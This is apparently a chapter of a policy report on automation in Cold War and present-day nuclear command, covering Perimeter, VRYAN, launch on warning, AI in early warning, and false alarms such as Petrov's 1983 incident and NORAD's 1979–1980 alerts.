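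The United States had the same problem but gave more of the authority to people. According to Blair, it pre-delegated the power to order nuclear retaliation to military commanders, in various forms, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Commanders could use this power if they had lost contact with the national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, conditions that resembled Perimeter's.

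Soviet command was much more centralised, so killing a few people in Moscow could have prevented any retaliation. Danilevich recalled that planners first worked on making sure no one could launch without permission, then faced "the opposite question" of how to guarantee a launch. This is Sagan's always-never dilemma, and a machine that only the top leadership could activate was one way to handle it. Horowitz suggests that autocrats like machines because they distrust their soldiers. This is consistent with the Soviet case, though none of the four witnesses gave it as the reason.

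By 1992 Danilevich instead favoured a reserve of mobile missiles and submarines that would be practically impossible for an attacker to destroy. He said planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage. He said of automatic launch that "automation is automation" and that it could cause an accidental war.

### Why keep a deterrent secret?

The Soviet Union hid the partly automatic retaliation system it was building, and a system the Americans didn't know about couldn't deter them. Soviet leaders did, however, try to persuade the Americans that retaliation was certain. Danilevich said that officials at every level repeated that a single American nuclear weapon would bring a full nuclear response, but that the leaders would actually have met to discuss what to do.

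Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, later explained that it was meant to calm his own side. Without it, a leader who received an uncertain warning had a few minutes to choose between launching on warning and perhaps never launching. With Perimeter, he could activate the system and wait, because retaliation would follow a real attack even if he was dead, and nothing would happen if the warning was false. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* similarly describes the original design as meant to guarantee retaliation while leaving time to cancel after a false signal.

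Soviet leaders had reason to want that time. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) recounts a 1972 exercise in which officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When they asked him to push a button for a practice launch, he trembled and wanted his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise.

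The secrecy fits Yarynich's explanation but doesn't prove it, since the Soviet state kept most things about its nuclear forces secret. If he was right, Perimeter doesn't fit the usual picture of automation as a way to act faster, because its designers automated the last resort so that people could take longer to decide whether to launch. An American who knew this in 1984 might have found Perimeter somewhat reassuring, if he also believed it would not go off by mistake.

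### VRYAN and the war scare

The KGB's VRYAN model was supposed to warn Soviet leaders before an attack. Its name comes from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

The model used thousands of weighted military, political and economic items to score Soviet power against American power, which was fixed at 100. According to the board, Soviet officials felt safe with a score of 60 or more and thought a score below 40 would leave them dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score had dropped to 45. The theory was that, with the score this low, Washington might soon be tempted to strike.

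KGB officers abroad also watched for preparations for a nuclear strike. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* quotes a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made detecting such preparations the service's "main objective" from 1981. Officers in London had instructions to look for lit windows in government buildings at night and for unusual blood-donor drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was spying for Britain, later said that, because Moscow had asked for alarming reports, his colleagues sent in ones they didn't believe.

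The advisory board described the resulting feedback loop, in which headquarters demanded signs of danger and officers supplied them. Their reports made the danger look greater, so headquarters demanded more. The reporting was biased in the same way as in the example of the military exercises, where the minister hears only about the fast ones. Here the minister also received a number calculated by a computer, which probably looked more objective than the officers' reports justified.

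The KGB feared a surprise attack ordered by American leaders, so it automated part of a judgment about war with VRYAN, a decision-support system that could not launch anything. There is no sign that the KGB worried about those leaders letting machines decide.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise in which officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. General Ivan Yesin of the Soviet missile forces said in an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse* that on 2 November, as the exercise began, the General Staff ordered secret measures to raise the missile forces' alert level. Kataev remembered the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" when his department arranged night shifts so that someone was always on duty.

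Analysts and historians disagree about how close this came to war. American intelligence analysts judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, but the advisory board wrote in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Some historians rank the episode with the Cuban missile crisis, while others see much of the alarm as part of a Soviet campaign against the new NATO missiles. Danilevich remembered great tension in 1983 but no war scare in the General Staff. He thought the KGB exaggerated what it did not understand.

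Yesin's account is good evidence that the Soviet military took precautions, but raising an alert is very different from deciding to attack. It is even harder to establish how much VRYAN contributed to the fear. The KGB, which ran the model, was more frightened than the General Staff, but its leaders had told it to search for signs of an attack, and that order could have caused the same alarm without a computer.

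### Ships that defend themselves

The clearest cases of Cold War automation were at sea. In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles, and the US Navy began to worry about its own ships. In 1980 it introduced Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself. In 1983 it added Aegis, a radar and computer system that directs a ship's longer-range missiles. In its most automatic setting, Aegis can also fire without further approval from the crew.

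A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above it when the missile is about 28 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in a minute and a half at 300 metres per second, or in about 40 seconds at twice the speed of sound. In that time the crew would have to notice the missile, agree that it was hostile, get permission and fire, possibly at several missiles at once.

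A human crew decided to fire on the *Eilat*. American ships would still have needed Phalanx even if every navy in the world had promised to keep a person in charge of each launch.

Crews can also leave the automatic setting off. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The navy had equipped the ship with a Phalanx, which could react in time, but in peacetime the crew had left it on standby.

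### An American Dead Hand?

Strategists had considered machines like Perimeter long before anyone in the West knew of one. In a passage reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "Doomsday Machine" that would retaliate by destroying most of humanity. He thought many people would see building one as the most provocative thing an opponent could do short of attacking. He rejected it for the United States because a failure would kill too many people and kill them "too automatically".

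There is no public evidence that the United States built an equivalent of Perimeter, though the system's discovery should have pushed Washington toward one if fear of a rival's automation leads states to automate. The United States had already retired its own communications rockets in 1991. When Blair published his account of Perimeter in 1993, The Independent compared the system to *Dr. Strangelove*. Reason's *Dr. Strangelaunch* called computer-controlled nuclear firing "a terrifying concept" and contrasted it with Congress's insistence on a man in the loop. Blair himself wanted both countries to take their missiles off alert and Washington to revoke any pre-delegation.

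American leaders' calm in 1993 is weaker evidence against the chain than it looks. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and they had little reason to fear a surprise attack. They also had submarines that could retaliate after one. Their calm doesn't show how they would have reacted if they had understood the November 1984 test when it happened.

Two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, did propose an equivalent in 2019, on the website War on the Rocks. In a passage that Klare quotes, they warned that "attack-time compression" might make the existing command system too slow. They suggested that an AI-based system might have to detect an attack, pick a response that leaders had chosen beforehand and give the order to the nuclear forces, which in effect means that the president would delegate the decision to a machine in advance. They repeated the proposal in 2024.

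"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" takes its name from the Soviet system but proposes automation for a different reason, which is that leaders may have too little time to respond to an attack. Klare writes that intercontinental missiles give as much as 30 minutes' warning, while some newer missiles could arrive in five. The warning would be just as short if a Russian president personally approved every launch, so this worry doesn't depend on Russia automating its decisions.

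Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave the best-known reply. When asked in 2019 whether the United States needed such a system, he said, "No. We do not." He described himself as one of the strongest supporters of military AI but made an exception for nuclear command. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons.

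Klare objects partly because no one has records of the run-up to a real nuclear attack between nuclear powers, so engineers would have to train the software on simulations and war games. The software would also have trouble judging context the way the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he decided that a missile warning was false.

The proposal is also weak because submarines at sea would survive an attack on Washington, so the United States could still retaliate after the first five minutes. It might lack someone to give the order, but successors to the president, or commanders given authority in advance, could give it. The United States relied on such arrangements in the Cold War. Giving commanders this authority has serious dangers, but it doesn't require software to recognise a nuclear war.

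Klare worries that the United States could reject a Dead Hand and still gradually come to depend on software for its information about an attack. In 2020 General John Hyten, the second-ranking US military officer, said that nuclear command would "operate in significant elements" of the Pentagon's new computer network for conventional war.

### Which links held

Cold War governments clearly concluded that their decisions were too slow or their leaders too exposed, which is the second link of the chain. The evidence includes American pre-delegation, the arithmetic of ship defence and Soviet testimony about decapitation. In each case, though, missiles were the main cause of that conclusion.

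The only evidence for the first link, a belief that the rival had delegated to machines, comes from the recollections of Danilevich and Korobushin. Their accounts make it plausible that Soviet planners watched American command systems and borrowed from them, but don't show that fear of American automation drove anyone to automate.

States did then delegate decisions, as the third link requires, but fewer than their fear might suggest. The navy let machines fire at missiles, where a mistake would usually do limited harm. For nuclear retaliation, the United States relied on commanders, and the Soviet Union probably kept a crew in the bunker.

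The Cold War hardly tested the fourth link, in which the rival notices and delegates further. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret until the rivalry was over, and the United States had no comparable machine for Soviet planners to discover. The Cold War therefore can't disprove the chain, but it does show that leaders who expect to lose the ability to respond will look for someone or something to respond for them. For the chain to work today, a rival's software would have to frighten leaders the way Pershing missiles did.

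## How much of the decision does launch on warning leave to people?

Under launch on warning, an older answer to the fear of responding too slowly, a state can keep a human in the loop while leaving that person very little to decide. A president still has to give the order, but sensors and computers supply the evidence of an attack, the incoming missiles' flight time sets the deadline, and officers have prepared the list of responses in advance.

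American planners considered launch on warning because they feared for their missile silos. In 1968 the Strategic Air Command studied a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman missile fields to keep the missiles from launching. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the command's planners considered firing on warning the best military answer, but "politically unacceptable". In 1970 Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, said the policy would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but he thought Washington might "be forced" into it if the silos became vulnerable. By October 1979 the option was in the American nuclear war plan.

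Each side also suspected the other of planning to launch on warning. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, told an American official that neither side would wait if it received warning of an attack. In the late 1970s the State Department reported that as much as 70% of the Soviet land-based missile force could be ready to launch in about three minutes. William Odom, a White House military aide, worried about how little warning this might leave the United States, but in 1979 he still recommended dropping the American option to launch on warning because he didn't trust the warning systems.

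### The time budget

A missile from the other side of the planet reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in about 15, according to Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018). Blair also gives times for most of the steps between detection and launch, but not for how long a satellite takes to detect the missile. For that step, the table uses the Pentagon's estimate of 90 seconds for Chinese satellites.

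| Step | Land-based missile (minutes) | Submarine missile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Warning crews assess it | 3 | 3 |
| A general briefs the president on the options | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The order goes out and the silo missiles leave | 5 | 5 |
| **Left for deciding** | **20** | **5** |

The fixed steps take ten minutes regardless of the missile's flight time. Halving a 30-minute flight therefore cuts the time for deciding by three quarters, from 20 minutes to five, and a ten-minute flight would leave no time to decide.

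Published estimates of the time the president would have to decide are well under 20 minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts' estimate of less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Blair estimates six minutes or less in some high-threat situations. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best.

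The table assumes that nobody loses time finding the president or setting up the call, and that the president can act on the satellite's report alone. But American practice requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, a rule called dual phenomenology. The curve of the Earth hides a distant missile from ground radar for much of its flight, and the American warning radars of the 1960s gave only about 15 minutes' notice. If the three-minute assessment starts when the radar reports, the president has 6.5 minutes left, close to Blair's figure. Waiting for the second sensor could therefore explain most of the difference between the table and the lower estimates.

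A submarine attack on the command system may leave no time for people to decide. In a 1981 Pentagon study, the attacks on command and communications came 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. The study found no combination of equipment and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order.

### Is the option worth having?

The case for launch on warning begins with missile silos, which can't move and can be destroyed by an accurate missile. Around 1971 the Defense Department expected Soviet missiles to threaten the Minuteman force by the middle of the decade, though intelligence analysts thought the danger was further off. If the United States launched its Minutemen before the Soviet warheads arrived, the warheads would hit empty silos. Harold Brown, who later supported putting the option in the war plan when he was defense secretary, argued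 in 1970 that just being able to launch on warning would make an attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition.

On this view, the option to launch on warning can deter without being used, because a Soviet planner only has to doubt that American missiles will still be in their silos when Soviet warheads arrive. Analysts at RAND, a research institute close to the Air Force, advised the United States in 1975 to develop the capability but not to declare it as policy. Similarly, under President Reagan's 1981 directive on nuclear war planning, the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response.

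This is a good argument about Soviet planners, but it overlooks the option's effect on Americans. Officers have to rehearse a quick launch to be capable of one, and Blair recalls practising it a hundred times in the early 1970s. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that official policy was to absorb the first wave of an attack, but that commanders never accepted this in practice. They built a system that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair calls this "jamming" the president. In exercises and real missile alerts, key advisers have often failed to join the emergency call in time, and sometimes the president has had only the head of Strategic Command on the line. The president is not obliged to launch, but refusing can be very hard with six minutes left and a general waiting for an answer.

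Opponents also argue that the warning may be wrong. In 1969 a White House analyst reported that half the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, and that a new satellite might produce one false alarm a year. Defenders replied that two different sensors would almost never be wrong at once. If a satellite and a radar each raised one ten-minute false alarm a year, and the alarms were independent, they would overlap about once in 26,000 years. But this calculation fails if both sensors report through the same faulty computer, and a defective chip has caused a false alarm before.

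Unlike a missile, a bomber can turn back if the alarm proves false. As early as 1960, National Security Council analysts doubted that American doctrine would allow anyone to launch "irrecallable" missiles on a warning system's evidence alone. The Reagan directive kept this distinction by requiring bombers to be ready to take off on warning.

Blair mainly argues that submarines make the hurry unnecessary, since they can wait at sea for months for an order. He would scrap the silo missiles. The submarines would still need an order from someone who had survived the attack, so he puts protecting the command system ahead of buying new missiles. The 1981 study shows that launch on warning is also a poor remedy for decapitation, because the attack on the leadership may arrive before the launch order can go out. The case for launch on warning looks weak for a state with submarines safely at sea,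 though it is stronger if the state doubts they would survive.

### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means altering nuclear forces so that nobody can launch them within minutes, for example by storing the warheads away from the missiles. This keeps a president from being rushed into a launch. American bombers are already in roughly this state, since they carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime and loading the whole force takes 12 to 24 hours. George W. Bush said as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks", and President Obama called for relying less on prompt launch, but neither changed the posture of the silo missiles.

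The main objection to de-alerting is that it could make a crisis worse. If two states keep their warheads in storage and one sees trucks leaving the other's depot, it might start loading its own missiles. Whichever finishes first could strike while the other's missiles are still unarmed, so both have a reason to start early. Each would also have to decide whether the other was preparing to attack or only catching up, which is Schelling's problem of the two armed men in the house.

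The reply is that winning this race is useful only if the winner can then disarm the loser. Blair writes that two American submarines are typically ready to launch in the Pacific, and that the submarine force there could quickly fire about 200 warheads. An enemy that armed its silos a day early would still face those warheads. Forces on high alert can also produce a race, and it would be faster, whereas rearming that takes a day at least gives leaders time to telephone each other. K. Wayne Smith, a National Security Council official in the early 1970s, warned that launch on warning could encourage one side to act rashly in a crisis.

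The reply holds only while some survivable weapons stay ready. If both states also de-alerted their submarines, or one of them had no reliable submarines, the first to rearm might gain an advantage. It therefore makes more sense to start with silo-based missiles, which create the pressure to launch quickly.

### American, Russian and Chinese postures

The United States keeps the option of prompt launch. Its latest Nuclear Posture Review dates from 2022 because President Trump decided to skip one. RSIS (2025), a Singapore research institute, describes that decision as a break with a practice dating from 1994. In September 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) still urged the major nuclear powers to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation.

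Russia's posture is harder to establish. President Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia plans to launch on warning. Blair held that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the country's warning systems improved, while Podvig has argued that the Soviet Union had no such posture. In *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Korda (2026) described Russia, like the United States, as relying on two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before authorising a launch.

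China's nuclear posture is changing the most. For decades it planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate later, perhaps after days. The Pentagon's report of December 2025 describes China as pursuing an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it launch before an enemy's first strike detonates. According to the Pentagon, as Korda relays it, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably then confirm the attack. The Pentagon also thinks China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles, but Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to corroborate this. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which the Heritage Foundation notes it would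 need to do in such a counterstrike.

Chinese policy documents are vaguer but compatible with this account. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) examines a November 2025 white paper that lists early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is building and repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) also finds that China maintains this promise while its interest in early warning counterstrike grows. Such a counterstrike is consistent with the promise as long as the warning is correct, but if China launched on a false alarm, it would break the promise while believing it was keeping it.

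Analysts disagree about how well China guards against such a mistake. Korda thinks China seems to be developing the same kind of two-sensor confirmation as the United States and Russia. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably lacks this safeguard, though they admit that no outsider can be very confident. They point to Chinese research on sensor fusion, in which software combines data from several sensors into one verdict. Fusion can make a system more accurate, but an officer who sees only "missile, 97%" may be unable to tell whether the radar and the satellite each detected it. Both accounts could be right about the equipment, since a state can own two kinds of sensor without requiring each to confirm an attack separately. Richter and Tom do not expect China to automate retaliation itself.

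### Which mistake China fears more

A warning system can raise a false alarm, reporting an attack that isn't happening, or give a false negative, missing a real one. In 2018 Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, examined 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. According to Richter and Tom's summary, the writers worried mainly about false negatives, unlike American military analysts. In an interview with Gady (2018), *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy*, Saalman said this concern reflects a long-standing fear of being caught off guard by another power's new technology or precision strike.

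Engineers who share this fear would probably make an automated warning system more sensitive. In an invented example, software gives every event in the sky a score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for harmless events and 4 for real missiles. An alarm set to go off at 3 misses 16% of real missiles and reacts to about 1.3 of every thousand harmless events. Lowering the setting to 2 cuts the misses to 2.3% but raises the false alarms to 23 per thousand harmless events, about 17 times as many. Any detector of this kind faces the same trade-off. Better software can reduce both kinds of mistake by moving the two groups of scores further apart, but someone still has to choose the setting.

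A sensitive alarm does little harm if people have hours to check it, but it becomes dangerous under launch on warning, which leaves them minutes. Richter and Tom cite a worrying sign that China is putting speed first. Its military praised an official at a missile research institute for removing security measures that slowed command.

Saalman's finding is limited evidence of Chinese policy, because technical authors don't set alert levels and 2018 is a long time ago in this field. She also said that Chinese planners recognised the danger of false alarms, and Richter and Tom describe several Chinese studies on suppressing them. Still, it makes strategic sense for Chinese and American analysts to differ. A missed attack is less disastrous for a country like the United States, whose submarines can retaliate anyway. China's stockpile stayed in the low 600s of warheads through 2024, and the Pentagon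 expects more than 1,000 by 2030. If Chinese analysts fear a missed attack because their country's weapons are vulnerable, that fear should fade as more of those weapons become able to survive an attack.

American AI may sustain the pressure to launch on warning. According to a 2018 Tsinghua University report that Saalman discusses, AI-assisted reconnaissance had increased Chinese and Russian concern about the United States tracking their mobile launchers, and states might have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war. The concern was that American software could find the launchers, not that Washington had delegated decisions to it.

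### Would AI add minutes or remove them?

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. But Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI in the Pentagon's nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" for now.

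Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks that AI in early warning could give leaders more time, though she worries about false alarms. Assessment and briefing take 3.5 minutes in the table, so if software made both instantaneous, the president would have 8.5 minutes to decide in a submarine attack instead of 5. That would help, but software can't shorten the wait for a missile to rise above the radar's horizon.

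Leaders would gain much more time if they trusted the software enough to act before radar confirmed the attack. For a land-based missile, they would have 20 minutes to decide instead of 6.5, but they would lose the check that protects them from satellite errors. Richter and Tom fear something similar in China, where operators short of time might accept a single high-confidence assessment from combined data instead of two separate confirmations.

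Leaders may not keep the minutes that faster software gains them. A government that knows its software can assess an attack in ten seconds may expect its officers, or itself, to respond sooner. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that a state afraid of being left behind in AI may automate more of its nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning. Launch on warning can also encourage the use of AI. The Jamestown Foundation noted in June 2025 that China's move toward launch on warning gives it more reason to use AI on its warning data.

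Earlier gains in warning time helped push the superpowers toward launch on warning, although leaders could have used the extra minutes to think. American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning in the 1960s, and by the mid-1970s satellites gave nearly 30. The satellites made launch on warning more practical, and American planners wrote it into the war plan. Soviet officials at first ruled out the policy because their sensors were too poor, but it became more plausible as the sensors improved. China is now developing better sensors and an early-warning counterstrike together. The growing threat to silos also pushed the superpowers toward launch on warning.

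The extra minutes help more if a government has decided not to launch until it knows a nuclear weapon has exploded. An early alert then gives the president time to leave Washington, and the submarines can wait for the order.

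## What did people add when warning systems gave false alarms?

A president deciding whether to launch on warning would depend on sensors and computers that have several times reported attacks that weren't happening. Each time, people decided that the alarm was false before anyone launched a weapon. The records don't show that a human in the loop is a reliable safeguard, though, because people also caused some of these alarms, prolonged others and in at least one case believed a false one.

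### 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov was a lieutenant colonel and software engineer in the Soviet forces. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time tuning the software of Oko, a network of early-warning satellites put into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He also regularly worked 12-hour shifts at its control centre near Moscow, so he probably knew its faults better than most duty officers did.

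Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". Korducki (2025) relates in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that the system rated its own report as highly reliable. The system then reported more launches, five in all, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

Petrov had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles, not five. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing. But the radars couldn't have detected missiles from America until many minutes after launch, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first. The small number of missiles was his best evidence, and the software had no information about how the United States would start a war. He telephoned his commanders and reported a false alarm.

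His reasoning was good, but it wasn't conclusive. Soviet leaders feared decapitation, which an enemy might attempt with a handful of missiles.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, later worked out what the satellite had probably seen. Cosmos 1382 was almost 32,000 kilometres up, looking at the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana at a very shallow angle. Its designers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. That night the satellite, the base and the sun lined up. If there were high clouds over Montana, above most of the absorbing air, they would have reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensors, where it would have looked like the hot gas from a rocket. Forden, Podvig and Postol admit that this explanation is a guess, but it fits with the Soviet Union apparently adding a satellite the following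 year that watched the same fields from a very different angle.

### How close was it?

Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine, but Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button." Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. The alarm went automatically to several higher command centres, any of which might have recognised it as false. Even if all of them had believed it, Podvig says, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command that merely made it possible to transmit a launch order. It would have given that order only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

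Podvig sounded less calm in the article he wrote with Forden and Postol, where they called the incident "all but disastrous" and said that the launch arrangements of the time were unclear. Those arrangements are still not fully clear. If Blair was right that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, a confirmed alarm in September 1983 would have been much more dangerous than Podvig allows.

Podvig's account seems the more likely one, because it explains how the command system worked step by step, while the claim that Petrov saved the world would be true only if every officer above him had failed. Petrov gave his superiors a correct second opinion after the computer had already sent them a wrong assessment. That took courage in an organisation proud of its computers, and he got little thanks for it. Investigators examined his conduct afterwards, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat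 for a system the military had rushed into service. His treatment would have given the next officer who doubted a computer a reason to hesitate before saying so.

### A training scenario, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. A simulated attack, meant for testing the computers, had got into the live display. Operators had seen false warnings before, but this one came from a simulation designed to look real. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that it had all the marks of a strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

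The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, but officers there also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) that officers noticed contradictions within 60 seconds. For example, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the radars detected none. In less than six minutes, senior officers on a conference call had judged the attack false.

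According to a headline in a later collection of records from the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles that an attack was under way. This is hard to reconcile with Brown's more reassuring version. He wrote within two weeks of the alarm and could question everyone involved, but he also had a motive to make the episode look orderly.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert, but the arms-control advocate Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's account is the better evidence on this point because it is specific and was given much sooner after the event.

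Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote secretly to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied brusquely. In private, the State Department's Soviet adviser Marshall Shulman conceded that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and said that official complacency about them disturbed him. The Air Force then built a separate test centre for $16 million so that nobody would have to run simulations on the live system again.

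### A 46-cent chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In early summer 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, investigated for the Senate. Podvig has since combined their findings with declassified records in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). His reconstruction of 3 June, in Washington time, runs roughly as follows:

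- **2:25** The Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine missiles, then 200. NORAD tells the command that it has detected nothing.
- **2:27** Bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start the engines.
- **2:28** NORAD reports all clear. The crews shut down their engines but stay on board.
- **2:31** The screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **2:39** The Pentagon's screen has also begun to show missiles, and the duty officer there calls a conference. A minute later NORAD assesses the information as false.
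- **2:49** The duty officer raises the call to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers.
- **2:51** The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- **2:54** NORAD formally reports that there is no attack.
- **2:58** The Strategic Air Command ends its alert, 33 minutes after the first false reading.

Hart and Goldwater found that people at every command post recognised the data as wrong within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the attacks displayed differed from post to post. The senators concluded that the equipment had failed but "the human part correctly evaluated it".

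Podvig is less impressed, and the timeline supports him. NORAD had denied the attack at least twice before the first conference began. The officers were following checklists, and no checklist covered a display that made no sense. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for the second conference. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer called it to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but calling it set off preparations for war, including the flight from the Pacific, which by their account took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

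Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault by running the same equipment again. The Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft a second time and kept them there for 13 minutes after the conference had ended, although by then everyone had reason to distrust the display. Starting an engine is easy to reverse, and the senators defended the practice because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. They also worried that if a burst of bad data came just before a real attack, confused officers might not respond in time.

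Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, came closer than anyone to acting on a false alarm. His former aide Robert Gates recalled that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Despite his experience, Brzezinski believed the alarm and was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again and changed his mind by reporting that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979 and Kimball in June 1980. The numbers fit June better, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November.

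Reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and go on alert themselves. A defense official could only hope that the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones. If they didn't, a faulty chip in Colorado could have led both sides to escalate, each reacting to the other's real preparations.

NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a screen that showed what it was sending out, which it previously had no way of knowing. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the bombers. These repairs were sensible, but Bowsher (1985), Congress's chief auditor, told it in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that "false events have not stopped".

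### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, the Olenegorsk radar in north-western Russia was working correctly when its officers detected a four-stage rocket off the coast of Norway. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but nobody had told the warning crew. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) notes that the rocket's altitude and range closely matched those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile.

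According to EUCOM, the US military's European command, Russia put nuclear forces on alert and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase he could use to authorise a launch. The tension lasted a few minutes. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's whole flight. According to the Nuclear Museum, Russian satellites were still watching the American missile fields and probably showed him that no full-scale attack was under way.

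A former CIA official called the 1995 rocket launch the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) cites several sources who say Moscow quickly saw the mistake and stood down. Their account is easier to believe, because a single rocket would have made a poor first strike and Yeltsin had little reason to expect an American attack that year.

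### How often it happened

The alarms that became famous are a tiny fraction of those that officers handled. American satellites look for heat, and many things besides missiles are hot. When the sensors pick up something odd, officers at the four command posts confer by telephone. Hart and Goldwater published the counts for 18 months:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
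| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with senior officers | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

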